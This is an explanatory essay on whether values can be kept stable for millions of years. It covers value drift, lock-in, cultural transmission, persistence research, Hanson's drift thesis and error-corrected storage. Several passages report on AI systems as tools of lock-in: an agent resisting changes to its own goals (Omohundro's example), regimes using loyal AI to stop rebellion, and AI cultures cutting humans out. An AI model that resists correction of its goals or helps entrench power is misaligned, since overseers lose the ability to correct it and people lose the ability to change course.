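# Can values be kept stable over very long times?

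## What it means for values to stay stable

Value stability is the persistence, over long periods, of what a person, a group or a machine ultimately wants. Over the longest periods, the question is whether human values, or any values that someone might choose, could last for thousands, millions or billions of years while generations succeed one another and minds gain the power to alter themselves. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have studied this question because the answer affects how far anyone today can shape the distant future. If every set of values eventually turns into something else, spreading good ones may have no lasting effect.

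Values have not stayed stable in the past. Brian Tomasik's essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* notes that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and equality of the sexes, and that humans value quite different things from their fish ancestors. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that the future could be different, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Part of the disagreement is about words, since writers on this subject use "values", "drift" and "lock-in" in several senses.

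### Values and beliefs

Values are what someone ultimately wants, and beliefs are their views about the facts. Both affect choices, so a change in behaviour doesn't show which of them changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may drop the preference even though she cares about her teeth as much as ever.

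The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this kind of change a simple mathematical form in 1977. Assign to every complete way the world could be, *w*, a number *u*(*w*) for how good the agent finds it. The worth of a proposition *X* is then the average of *u* over the worlds where *X* is true, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one:

*U*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *X*) · *u*(*w*)

When the agent learns that *A* is true, the worth of *X* becomes *U*(*A* and *X*). Value change, in these terms, is a change in *u* itself, and preferences can shift a good deal under this rule while *u* stays the same. Suppose healthy teeth count for 10 and cavities for 0, and the buyer expects healthy teeth with probability 0.9 if she uses fluoride and 0.6 if she doesn't. Fluoride toothpaste is then worth 9 to her and the plain kind 6. If she stops believing that fluoride helps, both are worth 6 and she no longer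 prefers one to the other, though she still values healthy teeth at 10 and cavities at 0.

Some authors have held that *u* never changes, and that every apparent change in a person's values comes from new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four arguments against this view. Good explanations of behaviour often cite imitation, upbringing or habit; appetites vary with hormones, blood sugar and age; people notice their own tastes changing; and self-restraint makes little sense unless a person's motives can change. The evidence about hormones shows only that wants fluctuate, not that a moral commitment can disappear. But together the four arguments make it hard to maintain that only beliefs change.

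Suppose a community wants the rule "no one may be owned" to hold for a million years. Its members might hold the rule as an ultimate value, wanting it for its own sake. Or they might hold it instrumentally, because they want people not to suffer and believe that ownership makes people suffer. In the second case the rule depends on that belief. Someone who persuades their descendants that a gentle form of ownership causes no suffering could end the rule without changing any of their ultimate values.

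This complicates the historical evidence. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who cites the fact that he has never attended church as a sign that human values are a "moving target". But a person who stops going to church because he no longer believes in God may still want the same things his grandparents wanted. How much values have changed also depends on what one counts as a value. The Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* gives examples in its notes on a talk by the economist Robin Hanson. People still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, so in that sense their values have hardly changed, but laws and mission statements clearly have.

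### Drift and endorsed change

Value change is any alteration in values, whatever its cause. Endorsed change is change that the holders of the earlier values would approve of if they understood how it came about. Value drift is change that the earlier values did not guide and that their holders would not approve of.

Suppose the founders of the community had only human beings in mind when they wrote the rule. Four centuries later their descendants build digital minds and, after decades of argument, decide that such a mind is a "someone". The founders might well approve if they heard the argument. Suppose instead that after a war the rulers profit from prisoners' labour, and within two generations everyone reads "no one" as "no citizen". Only the second change is drift, although the text of the rule stays the same in both cases.

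Some hard cases fall between the two. The founders' commitment to open argument could lead by steps of reasoning to conclusions they would have hated, so that their values guided a change they would reject. The test is also hypothetical, and after a few centuries nobody can ask the founders. Authors use the terms differently too. Hanson applies "value drift" to any difference between the values of ancestors and descendants, while Tomasik defines goal preservation as preventing goal drift, except perhaps where an agent's current goals approve of the change.

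In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says that the values that might persist include some that contain a procedure for their own revision. A community could therefore try to preserve a procedure, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, without fixing its results. Value stability means a high probability that given values, or a given procedure for revising them, will persist for a given time.

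### Stability and lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues take the probability to be the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. They can therefore say that an institution is "50% likely to be very stable", meaning that they are unsure whether this observer would give it excellent odds.

The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance per year that the values are lost. If it is constant, the chance that they survive *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, or roughly e^(−*hT*). At a hazard rate of one in a thousand per year, a rule has an even chance of lasting about 700 years, but only about a one in 10^434 chance of lasting a million. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the community needs a hazard rate of about one in 9.5 million per year.

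The hazard need not stay constant, though. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that can very probably hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods cover more than 1.3 million years. If each carries a 1% risk of failure, the government survives all seventeen with a probability of about 84%. In its first decade it is no safer than an institution with a constant hazard of one in a thousand per year, which would almost certainly fail over the full span. Observers can therefore infer less than one might think from an early record of failures about what a self-improving institution could do. The calculation assumes that each period secures a longer one at the same risk.

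Lock-in is related to stability but distinct from it. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before that time and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction qualifies, as does the departure of independent groups to colonise space in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently impossible. Global value lock-in occurs when many values could have come to guide powerful actors before a certain time, but afterwards all of those actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

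Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) had defined lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Such a definition needs to specify for whom change is almost impossible. If the community hands enforcement of its rule to machines designed to dislike any amendment, the machines will be able to change the rule but never will. MacAskill objects to "cannot escape" definitions for the same reason. He counts rulers who could change course but won't among the central cases that the word "lock-in" should cover.

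The newer definition doesn't require anything to stay the same. MacAskill suggests that whether the United States or China came to dominate the world could determine a great deal about the long run, even if the dominant regime later changed beyond recognition. The definition also covers both a rash decree and the settled conclusion of a thoughtful society, as Finnveden and colleagues concede. And it sets no minimum for the drop in uncertainty, so whether something meets it is a matter of degree.

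### Five pictures of the long-run future

Finnveden and colleagues set their own view beside four rivals. The fate of the community's rule differs in each.

- **Extinction.** Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years, and the rule goes with it.
- **Evolution towards fitness.** Intelligent life spreads to the stars and rapidly evolves towards maximal reproduction. The rule lasts only if keeping it helps a population to grow, or at least doesn't slow it down.
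- **Moral convergence.** Reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. The rule survives if it serves that goal, whatever the founders did.
- **Permanent unpredictability.** At no point can anyone foresee what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years. The rule may happen to be in force in the year one million, but nobody could have made that likely.
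- **Contingent stability.** Societies can fix many of their features for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes, so a great deal depends on what happens early.

The first three pictures treat the outcome as more or less settled. Finnveden and colleagues argue for contingent stability, mainly that it is feasible. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but they accept that one could make a reasonable case for any of the first three pictures as the probable outcome, since people may never build the institutions that they could.

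Values might also stop changing without anyone having preserved the ones they chose. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, separates two processes that he thinks MacAskill's earlier book ran together. A power with stable values might take over the world and forbid deviation, or decentralised competition in a stable universe might make the fittest values the most common. Values can stop changing under either process, but the second would preserve the founders' value, "no one may be owned", only if it happened to be among the fittest.

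### Two positions

Calling value stability a solvable engineering problem means claiming that, for any period and any tolerable chance of failure, however small, some design can keep values stable within those limits, using methods that people can identify and requiring only sacrifices that the holders of the values would accept. Calling it an insurmountable obstacle means claiming that every design leaves some source of failure, so the risk of failure per unit of time never falls below a certain level.

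To show that values can be kept stable, an optimist needs only one design, but every part of it has to work. A sketch of a machine that would work if nothing unexpected happened isn't enough. A pessimist has to identify a source of failure that no design can escape, which a long list of failed empires doesn't do.

The size of the minimum hazard matters as much as whether one exists. An irreducible hazard of one in a billion per year would make the pessimist right in principle, but the community's rule would still have a 99.9% chance of lasting its million years. Over a billion years the chance falls to 37%, and over a trillion to practically nothing. Finnveden and colleagues are accordingly most confident about millions of years on Earth, which they think is compatible with complete stagnation. Longer spans require space travel and could bring encounters with aliens or unforeseeable physical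 events. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and they consider a probability of at least 20% a fairly robust estimate. They also admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

A community that bans new technology and new philosophy may remove most occasions for its values to change, but many of its members would find the stagnation unbearable. In that case, the ban doesn't solve the problem by the standard above.

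Hardly anyone in this debate defends the strict pessimistic claim. Tomasik leans towards thinking that goal preservation is "pretty hard", but allows that clever solutions may exist. In a 2018 passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson grants that people may someday "coordinate to overrule the universe" on drift, but doubts that they are anywhere near doing so now.

### What each side assumes

The optimistic case rests on four assumptions. The first is that people can copy values exactly by storing whole minds, human or artificial, in digital form with error correction. The second is that agents protect their goals. Tomasik cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who imagined a book-loving agent that resists an arsonist's attempt to make it love burning books, because the change would be a disaster by its present goals. The third is that drift can be detected, for instance by waking an untouched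 copy of the original mind and asking what it thinks of its successors. The fourth is that rivals can be contained, which Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power could do. All four depend on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody has solved it yet, but suspect that enough time and effort would.

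Pessimists argue that humans seem to keep their values in a mass of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and that if artificial minds do the same, nobody can isolate their values from what they learn. Immortality alone wouldn't keep values stable. Hanson points out that firms, cities and software can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Pessimists also expect errors to accumulate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Tomasik quotes, argues that an AI that modifies itself a billion times is bound to go wrong somewhere if it cannot prove its changes correct, because each change carries its own chance of failure.

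New situations make old goals ambiguous. Finnveden and colleagues note that nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas raised by new technology, because they recorded too little of their views. The founders' rule likewise doesn't settle whether a person may own a copy of her own mind, or whether a mind designed to enjoy being property counts as owned.

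The remaining pessimistic assumption is that competition selects among values even when no individual's values change, as some holders gain wealth and power and others lose them. Hanson calls this process influence drift. He accepts that engineers might build AIs whose values are stored in small, redundant, insulated modules, but he still expects their values to drift through influence drift and competition.

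## How values pass from one human generation to the next

Nobody can yet copy a human mind, so a value outlives the people who hold it only if others learn it from them. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* explains that researchers call this transmission vertical when it runs from parents to children, horizontal between peers, and oblique from elders to young people who are not related to them. In the community that wants "no one may be owned" to last, a child hears the rule at home, argues about it with friends, and comes across it again at school and in the law.

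### Parents, peers and institutions

The sociologist Melvin Kohn divided the passing of values from parents to children into steps, which *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work* describes. Parents' social position affects how much freedom they have in their jobs, which affects what they value and, in turn, how they bring up their children. The children form an impression of their parents' values and may adopt the values they perceive. Kohn and his colleagues surveyed parents and their children aged 13 to 25, and found strong links between each step and the next. Transmission can fail at any step. Parents who change jobs may come to value obedience more, and children may misread their parents, or understand them and disagree.

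Some values, beliefs and tastes pass from parents to children more readily than others. One early survey of undergraduates, their parents and their friends found that parents transmitted religion and party politics more strongly than belief in horoscopes or a taste for coffee. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* describes a study of 98 East German students and their parents, in which concern for others carried over between generations better than the pursuit of status and power. Parents and children also share genes, incomes and neighbourhoods, so similarity between them doesn't prove that teaching caused it.

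A value can survive even if parents don't pass it on to all their children. Suppose that in each generation 5% of the children of people who keep a rule abandon it, and nobody else takes it up. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, only 13% of the families that began with the rule still keep it. Suppose instead that friends, schools and courts also win over 15% of the children whose parents don't keep it. If *p* is the share of people who keep the rule, the next generation's share is 0.95*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*), which settles at 75% from any starting point. But if a war closes the schools and the 15% falls to 2%, the share falls towards 29%, even though parents teach the rule as well as before.

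Evidence from Europe suggests that institutions can have this kind of effect on whole countries. *United in Diversity*, which uses surveys from 1992 to 2011, finds that the longer a country has belonged to the European Union, the closer its values come to those of the founding members. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) finds that ex-communist states that joined the Union moved towards the West's emphasis on personal freedom, while a new cultural divide grew along Europe's new geopolitical boundary. Countries that were already moving that way may have been more eager to join, so membership may not explain all of the convergence.

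### When following tradition pays

Changed circumstances can also make an inherited value a disadvantage. *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (Nunn, 2022) uses a simple model to work out when people benefit from copying their elders. Each person chooses one of two actions for life. The action that suits the current state of the world has a payoff of β, and the other has a payoff of −β. In each generation, there is a probability Δ that a shock resets the world to either of its two states with equal odds.

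Non-traditionalists spend κ to find out the current state, so they always earn β − κ. Traditionalists spend nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation. If *x* is the share of traditionalists, their expected payoff Π satisfies

Π = (1 − Δ) · [(1 − *x*)β + *x*Π]

After a shock, a copied action is as likely to be wrong as right, so the expected payoff is zero. Without a shock, traditionalists do as well as whoever they copied, which means β if that person had checked the facts and Π if that person was another traditionalist. Solving for Π gives β(1 − *x*)(1 − Δ) / (1 − *x*(1 − Δ)). This falls as *x* rises, because fewer people are left who check. The two kinds of people do equally well when the share of traditionalists is

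*x*\* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

Tradition therefore survives only if κ/β is greater than Δ, meaning learning is hard enough relative to how often the world changes. When β = 10 and κ = 2, 79% of people follow tradition if a shock comes once in 20 generations on average. The share falls to 56% at one shock in 10 generations and to zero at one in 5.

People who follow a useful tradition rarely know why it is useful. Nunn's example is the Latin American custom of boiling maize with limestone or ash, which prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. Cooks kept the custom for generations before anyone knew about niacin. Nunn thinks tradition works because people hold to it with conviction and don't recalculate its benefits. In this way, a practice that began as a means to an end can become something people want for its own sake.

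The same conviction makes people slower to adapt when the world does change. In the model, non-traditionalists switch at once, and traditionalists switch only when they happen to copy someone who already has. After *t* generations without another shock, the share still choosing the old action is *x*^*t*, where *x* is the share of traditionalists. In a society that is 80% traditionalist, about half the people still choose it after three generations, and the share falls below 1% only after 21 generations, or roughly five centuries. Nunn calls the gap between inherited and currently best behaviour "mismatch". For example, the economist David Atkin found that Indians who move to another state keep much of their home state's taste in food, even though that food costs more in their new state. The most affected migrants eat 7% fewer calories than they would on the local diet.

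Mismatch is an error only when judged by material payoffs. A community that still refuses to own slaves after slavery becomes profitable would also count as mismatched, but its members wouldn't consider that a mistake. In the model, though, tradition only delays the point at which such a community abandons its rule. Once the rule becomes materially disadvantageous, the share of people who follow it shrinks by the same proportion in every generation.

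### Traits that lasted for centuries

Economists have found many apparent cases of such slow fading. Nunn reviews work showing that trust, fertility and women's employment among the descendants of immigrants still vary with the country their ancestors left. In the United States, support for gun ownership is higher in places that were on the frontier for longer. In southern counties that had more enslaved people in 1860, white residents today express more racial resentment and more often oppose affirmative action. Survey data on parents and children indicate that families pass on this bias.

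Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argue that much of the statistical evidence for such legacies is weaker than it looks. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so data from 250 towns contain much less information than 250 independent cases. They generated pairs of unrelated geographical patterns and tested whether one predicted the other. When they used a standard method that ignores this resemblance, 38% of the tests gave a *t*-statistic above 2, which researchers normally expect to happen by chance about 5% of the time.

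Conley and Kelly took one leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies in major journals and corrected it for geographical trends and for the similarity of neighbouring places. Only two results remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at 10%. They write that history's legacies may be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

Their criticism applies most directly to comparisons of places. It applies less to research on immigrants' descendants, because that research compares people who now live in the same country, though neighbouring ancestral countries also resemble each other. Surveys of parents and children avoid the problem but cover only two generations. None of this research shows that a value has stayed stable for a thousand years. Even where a tradition has clearly lasted, its content may have changed. Tomasik remarks, for example,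 that early Christians would probably consider many liberal forms of modern Christianity heretical.

### Whether societies are converging

The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries similar questions since 1981. Political scientists summarise the answers on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasising survival to emphasising self-expression. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), countries' positions on these scales correlate at .92 and .95 from one wave of the survey to the next.

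These figures show that countries keep their positions relative to one another. If every country became more secular by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though values had changed everywhere. High correlations over a few years are also compatible with a large change over a century. The waves are about six years apart, and if the changes in each were independent, a correlation of .95 would fall to .36 after 20 waves, and one of .92 would fall to .19. Some of the movement between waves is probably measurement error, so the underlying order is probably steadier than this calculation implies.

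Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, points to evidence that some differences between societies are growing, though many scholars expected economic growth to make societies more alike. Across 40 questions in an international survey, the spread between countries rose by 28% from 1981 to 2022. On whether children should learn obedience, it rose by 42%. The pattern held when researchers compared only countries that had taken part in the same survey waves. Hanson, in *World Value Drift*, notes that the data cover 406,185 people in 76 nations. He adds that the seven questions with the most divergence all concern individual freedom versus obedience to the group, such as whether homosexuality or euthanasia is justifiable.

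Talhelm adds a comparison within China, where rice farming once forced villagers to share irrigation and labour in a way that wheat farming didn't. He measured collectivism using census data such as how many people live alone and how many households span three generations. In 1982 its correlation with a province's rice farming was .18, too weak to distinguish from chance. By 2020 it was .38, although rice provinces had grown slightly faster than wheat provinces. But with only about 30 provinces, the rise could itself be chance. Rice also grows mainly in the south and wheat in the north, so the comparison may suffer from the geographical confusion that Conley and Kelly describe.

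Talhelm suggests that wealth sometimes gives people the means to act on values they already had. Poor people with different values may live alike because they can't afford to do otherwise. If he is right, some of the divergence since 1981 reflects new opportunities rather than new ultimate values. The European Values Study began collecting newer data for its *Survey 2026* in December 2025.

### Change within a lifetime

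A society's values can change because individuals change their minds or because people with other values replace them. A single survey can't separate these causes, since a difference between 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds may come from their age or from when they grew up. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that few researchers have followed the same adults for more than three years.

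*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The participants were aged 16 to 84 at the start and belonged to four generations: the Silent Generation (born 1925–1945), Baby Boomers (1946–1964), Generation X (1965–1979) and Millennials (1980–1992) (birth years from VU Amsterdam, *What we find important changes over time*, 2025). Achievement and conformity stayed stable within individuals and differed little between generations. Security became more important in all four generations. Most of the other change occurred among Millennials, while older people's values changed more slowly.

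Each generation valued hedonism, or enjoying life, more than the one before, but Millennials in their twenties valued it no less 12 years later. A value can therefore spread through a society without anyone changing their mind. If 20% of an older generation holds a value and 60% of the generation that replaces it does, support triples by the time the older people have died. However, this evidence covers only 12 years in one wealthy country, and the oldest Millennials were still in their thirties at the end.

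Demanding commitments may be less durable than these broad priorities. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, counts how many of its author's acquaintances kept their commitment to altruism over five years. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Of 16 people committed at about the 50% level, 9 stayed at that level, and of 22 at about the 10% level, 8 did. The percentages represent how central altruism was to their lives, not strictly how much money they gave. Most of those the author spoke to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Many had since moved to a different city, started a job, married or had children.

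If the yearly risk were constant, these figures would imply losses of about 11% a year in the first group and 18% in the second. The author chose people who had kept in touch, which probably hides some departures. Someone who gives less after having a child may want the same things as before but face new demands. A reader of the post counted 17 early members of one organisation in the movement and judged that about 75% were still highly dedicated after six and a half years, a loss of between 4% and 5% a year. A comment two years later predicted that the rate would fall the longer people stayed. Samples this small can't settle whether it does, but the answer matters because long-term stability requires a falling rate of loss.

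### Four causes of past instability

Evidence from families and surveys shows values changing gradually, but governments often fall within a few years, and their official values fall with them. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden and colleagues name four causes of such failures and ask whether each has to continue.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a country without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign interference, and Finnveden and colleagues consider one feasible if enough of the world wanted it. MacAskill's Forethought essay suggests that rival powers could also keep each other out indefinitely if defence became much easier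 than attack.

Ageing and death force every regime to hand power to successors who may think differently. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both can be right if most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing but long-lived parties change course when their leaders die. Succession may not continue, because medicine might end ageing and AI systems don't age.

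New technology changes which values help a group succeed. Farming brought people together in larger numbers and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These changes would stop once a civilisation had invented every important technology. Finnveden and colleagues think the changes could stop mattering earlier if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

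A rebellion succeeds when soldiers and officials join it or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to defeat a state whose forces stay loyal. A regime that replaced its human soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would remove the danger of defection, and if it were powerful enough, it could also defeat any uprising by the rest of the population.

So none of the four has to continue, but ending them would be hard. Rebellion stops being a threat only if AI systems stay loyal, which requires solving alignment. The dominant coalition that would limit the effect of new inventions also needs loyal AI. Finnveden and colleagues use the list, which they don't present as complete, to show that past failures are weak evidence about a future with different technology.

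### Hanson's cultural drift thesis

A world without invasions or revolutions might still lose its values, and Hanson thinks peace makes this more likely. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he divides cultural change into three kinds. In the first, people follow an old programme for responding to circumstances, such as behaving differently when crowded. In the second, selection favours cultures that work better. The third, which he calls drift, is all other change, which people have no particular reason to think helps a culture survive.

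Hanson's cultural drift thesis starts from an analogy with biology. As *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* sets it out, evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and the same holds for cultures. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that the conditions for selection between cultures were good 300 years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, all reluctant to change. Famine, war and disease often tested them, and neighbours soon replaced any that went astray.

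Since then, Hanson argues, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and the world's elites have merged into one dominant culture. Wealth and peace have weakened selection, so cultures rarely die. Activists have made the remaining cultures change faster from within, and the world economy now doubles in less than 20 years. With less variety, weaker selection and faster change, mistakes should accumulate. Hanson's clearest example is low fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double every 20 years, could then take over. At that rate, such a group would grow more than 30,000-fold in three centuries.

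Hanson supports the argument with evidence from companies. Managers have money at stake and can dismiss almost anyone, yet company cultures usually decay. Industries improve mainly because better firms replace worse ones. He admits that civilisations may behave differently, and that he uses firms partly because they are easier to study.

Surveys show that national values have grown further apart since 1981, which is evidence against a single world culture. Hanson could answer that his claim is about elites, whereas the surveys sample whole populations. But if populations still differ that much, the variety that selection needs hasn't vanished. One reader of Hanson's later post *The End of Culture* goes further and argues that cable television and social media have broken up an earlier shared culture.

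Hanson's definition of drift also covers changes that people chose. Campaigners who ended slavery changed their culture on purpose, and many people who had held the older values came to approve. Hanson replies that the winners of such struggles always celebrate the result, and he asks how far anyone should trust them. His warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the changes were mistakes. Falling birth rates are also a doubtful example of drift. Talhelm describes them as a consistent effect of modernisation across many countries, which looks more like a common response to new circumstances than an accumulation of random errors. Hanson allows for predictable drift, as people revert to habits that selection once suppressed, but this makes his thesis harder to test.

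A culture that survives isn't necessarily a good one. A reader of Hanson's *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complains that he uses "adaptive" for several things at once: a culture that spreads, people who have many children, and an AI that earns profits for its owner. Hanson answers the general worry by saying that lineages that fail to adapt disappear and can then achieve nothing else.

That post is more hopeful than *Our Big Oops*. Hanson suggests that human-level AI, or emulations of human brains, could end cultural drift if they arrive before the present civilisation declines. Most people resist letting markets run more of human life but seem willing to let them run the world of AIs, where competition could restore strong selection. He thinks this could fail because people might love AIs so much that they protect them from markets, or fear them so much that they tie them by law to human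 culture. In *The End of Culture* he proposes a wider effort to steer culture deliberately, by learning how to manage cultures, building more competent governments, and persuading people to value adaptation.

Hanson's remedy wouldn't keep human values stable. Market selection among AIs would favour whatever values compete best, and "no one may be owned" might not be among them. A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* points out that an obvious adaptation for AI cultures would be to cut humans out. Hanson fears a law that would hold AIs to human culture, whereas Finnveden and colleagues' plan for preserving values depends on AIs that stay faithful to what their makers want.

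### Whether ours are likely to be the values that last

Tomasik doubts that present values will survive, whatever the mechanism. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that can do science and notices that tails have been getting longer since the dinosaurs died out. It might wrongly predict that they will keep getting longer. Tomasik thinks people make the same mistake when they expect the growth of compassion over the past few centuries to continue for good. He also argues that, since life has existed on Earth for billions of years, it would be very surprising if the values of 21st-century humans were the ones that lasted for billions more. Someone who believes he is the smartest person alive is almost certainly wrong, and people who think their own values will endure may be making a similar error.

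Tomasik's argument is a reasonable starting point, but other evidence can change the odds a great deal. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or some 12,000 generations. If exactly one of them fixed its values permanently, and nothing set it apart from the others, each would have a one in 12,000 chance of being that generation. But no generation before the computer could store a goal exactly or build a machine to pursue it. If only generations with computers are candidates, the chance for each depends on how many will have the opportunity before one takes it. It could be one in ten or one in a thousand, and Tomasik's argument doesn't supply the number of candidates. Members of a generation whose values do last could also have used the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that their values wouldn't.

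MacAskill argues that past changes in values do not show that values will keep changing. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. This analogy shows only that an unpredictable process can end, so MacAskill also gives reasons to think that changes in values will end. He argues that people have lacked control over the future because they die, cannot determine their successors' values and cannot build institutions that reliably represent their goals after their death. Technology could remove all three limits. Finnveden and colleagues add that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is one in a thousand, the chance that it still hasn't done so after 10,000 years is less than one in 20,000.

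Tomasik accepts much of this. He compares preserved goals to a hole on a golf course. A wandering ball may drop in and stay, but it might never fall in, or something might knock it out again. He and MacAskill differ mainly over how far values will drift before they settle. Tomasik expects so much drift that the values that settle may be almost completely alien to people today. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that AGI will arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive and compress the relevant inventions into years or decades, so that people with roughly present-day values would use them. But he expects this century to settle only about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, which leaves ample room for the drift Tomasik predicts.

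## Storing values without error over millions of years

Children learn their parents' values imperfectly, but a computer can copy a file without changing a single bit. Optimists about value stability therefore hope to move values, or the minds that hold them, into digital storage. The first question is how rarely the storage would have to fail for this to work for a million years.

### How rare failure has to be

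If the hazard rate is constant, a value that must survive *T* years with probability *p* can face a hazard of at most about −ln(*p*)/*T* per year. For a 90% chance of survival, the limit is about one in 9.5 million per year over a million years, and one in 9.5 billion per year over a billion. This limit covers all causes of loss combined, so if ten independent dangers threaten the community's rule that no one may be owned, each can contribute on average only about one in 95 million per year over a million years.

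Nobody can confirm such figures by waiting. A store that has run for a thousand years without failing could still have a one in 330 chance of failing each year, because about one in twenty such stores would last that long by luck. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly chance is below one in 9.5 million would take about 28 million years without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often small parts fail and calculate how often a system of many parts would. The result is only as reliable as their assumptions about whether the parts fail together.

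### Copies, repairs and codes

Suppose the community keeps its rule in several files. Each file has a 1% chance of corruption per year, independently of the others, and once a year a machine compares them and overwrites them all with the majority version. With three files, the community loses the rule if at least two are corrupted in the same year. The probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000 per year. With 21 files, at least 11 have to be corrupted in the same year. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 files out of 21, and the chance that any particular 11 are all corrupted is one in 10^22, so the yearly risk is about 3 in 10^17.

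The yearly repair matters as much as the number of files. Without it, damage would build up, and about half the files would be corrupt after 69 years, however many there were. If the machine compared the 21 files only once a decade, the risk would rise to about 9 in 100 million per year, and the community would have an 8% chance of losing its rule within a million years.

Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, calculated how checking for hidden damage affects the risk of data loss in a pair of disks that hold the same data. They assumed that hidden damage occurs five times as often as visible failure. If nobody checks, the pair has a 79% chance of losing data within 50 years. With three checks a year, the chance falls to 0.8%.

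Error-correcting codes protect against scattered errors with less storage than whole copies need. The Hamming code, for example, protects four bits of data with three extra bits. Each extra bit records whether the number of ones in a group of three data bits is odd or even, and the groups overlap so that every data bit belongs to a different combination of them. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the machine flips it back. The code takes seven bits, whereas storing each of the four data bits three times would take twelve.

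In their Forethought paper, Finnveden and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, for long enough messages, a fixed percentage of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. If each bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping between repairs, the theoretical minimum is about 9% more storage. Error correction can't help if a meteor destroys the whole computer, so a community would still need copies in other places.

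### Computing with unreliable parts

A mind that applies the rule has to compute as well as remember, and machines can make errors while computing, including while they count votes. Gács (1986) points out that even information a computer holds only briefly can decay, so the machine has to maintain it actively.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how to build a reliable machine from parts that each err with probability ε. One such part takes three inputs and outputs whatever at least two of them carry. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

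η\* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Here 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two inputs are wrong, and the other terms account for the part's own mistakes. Suppose ε is 1% and the inputs are wrong 20% of the time. One round of voting cuts the error rate to 11%, and further rounds cut it to 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%. It can't fall below 1%, because the part that takes the last vote can also err. If ε is one-sixth or more, each round raises the error rate toward 50%, the same as a coin toss.

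Von Neumann dealt with the remaining errors by sending every message along a bundle of wires. A signal on at least 93% of the wires means yes, a signal on at most 7% means no, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, further layers of parts shuffle the wires and push the share of active ones back towards 0% or 100%. If each part errs 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations. With 10,000 wires, according to a later correction of his figures, it malfunctions in about three of every ten billion operations. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and that 25% more wires would make it 1,600 times as reliable. This design works only if each part errs less than about 1.1% of the time.

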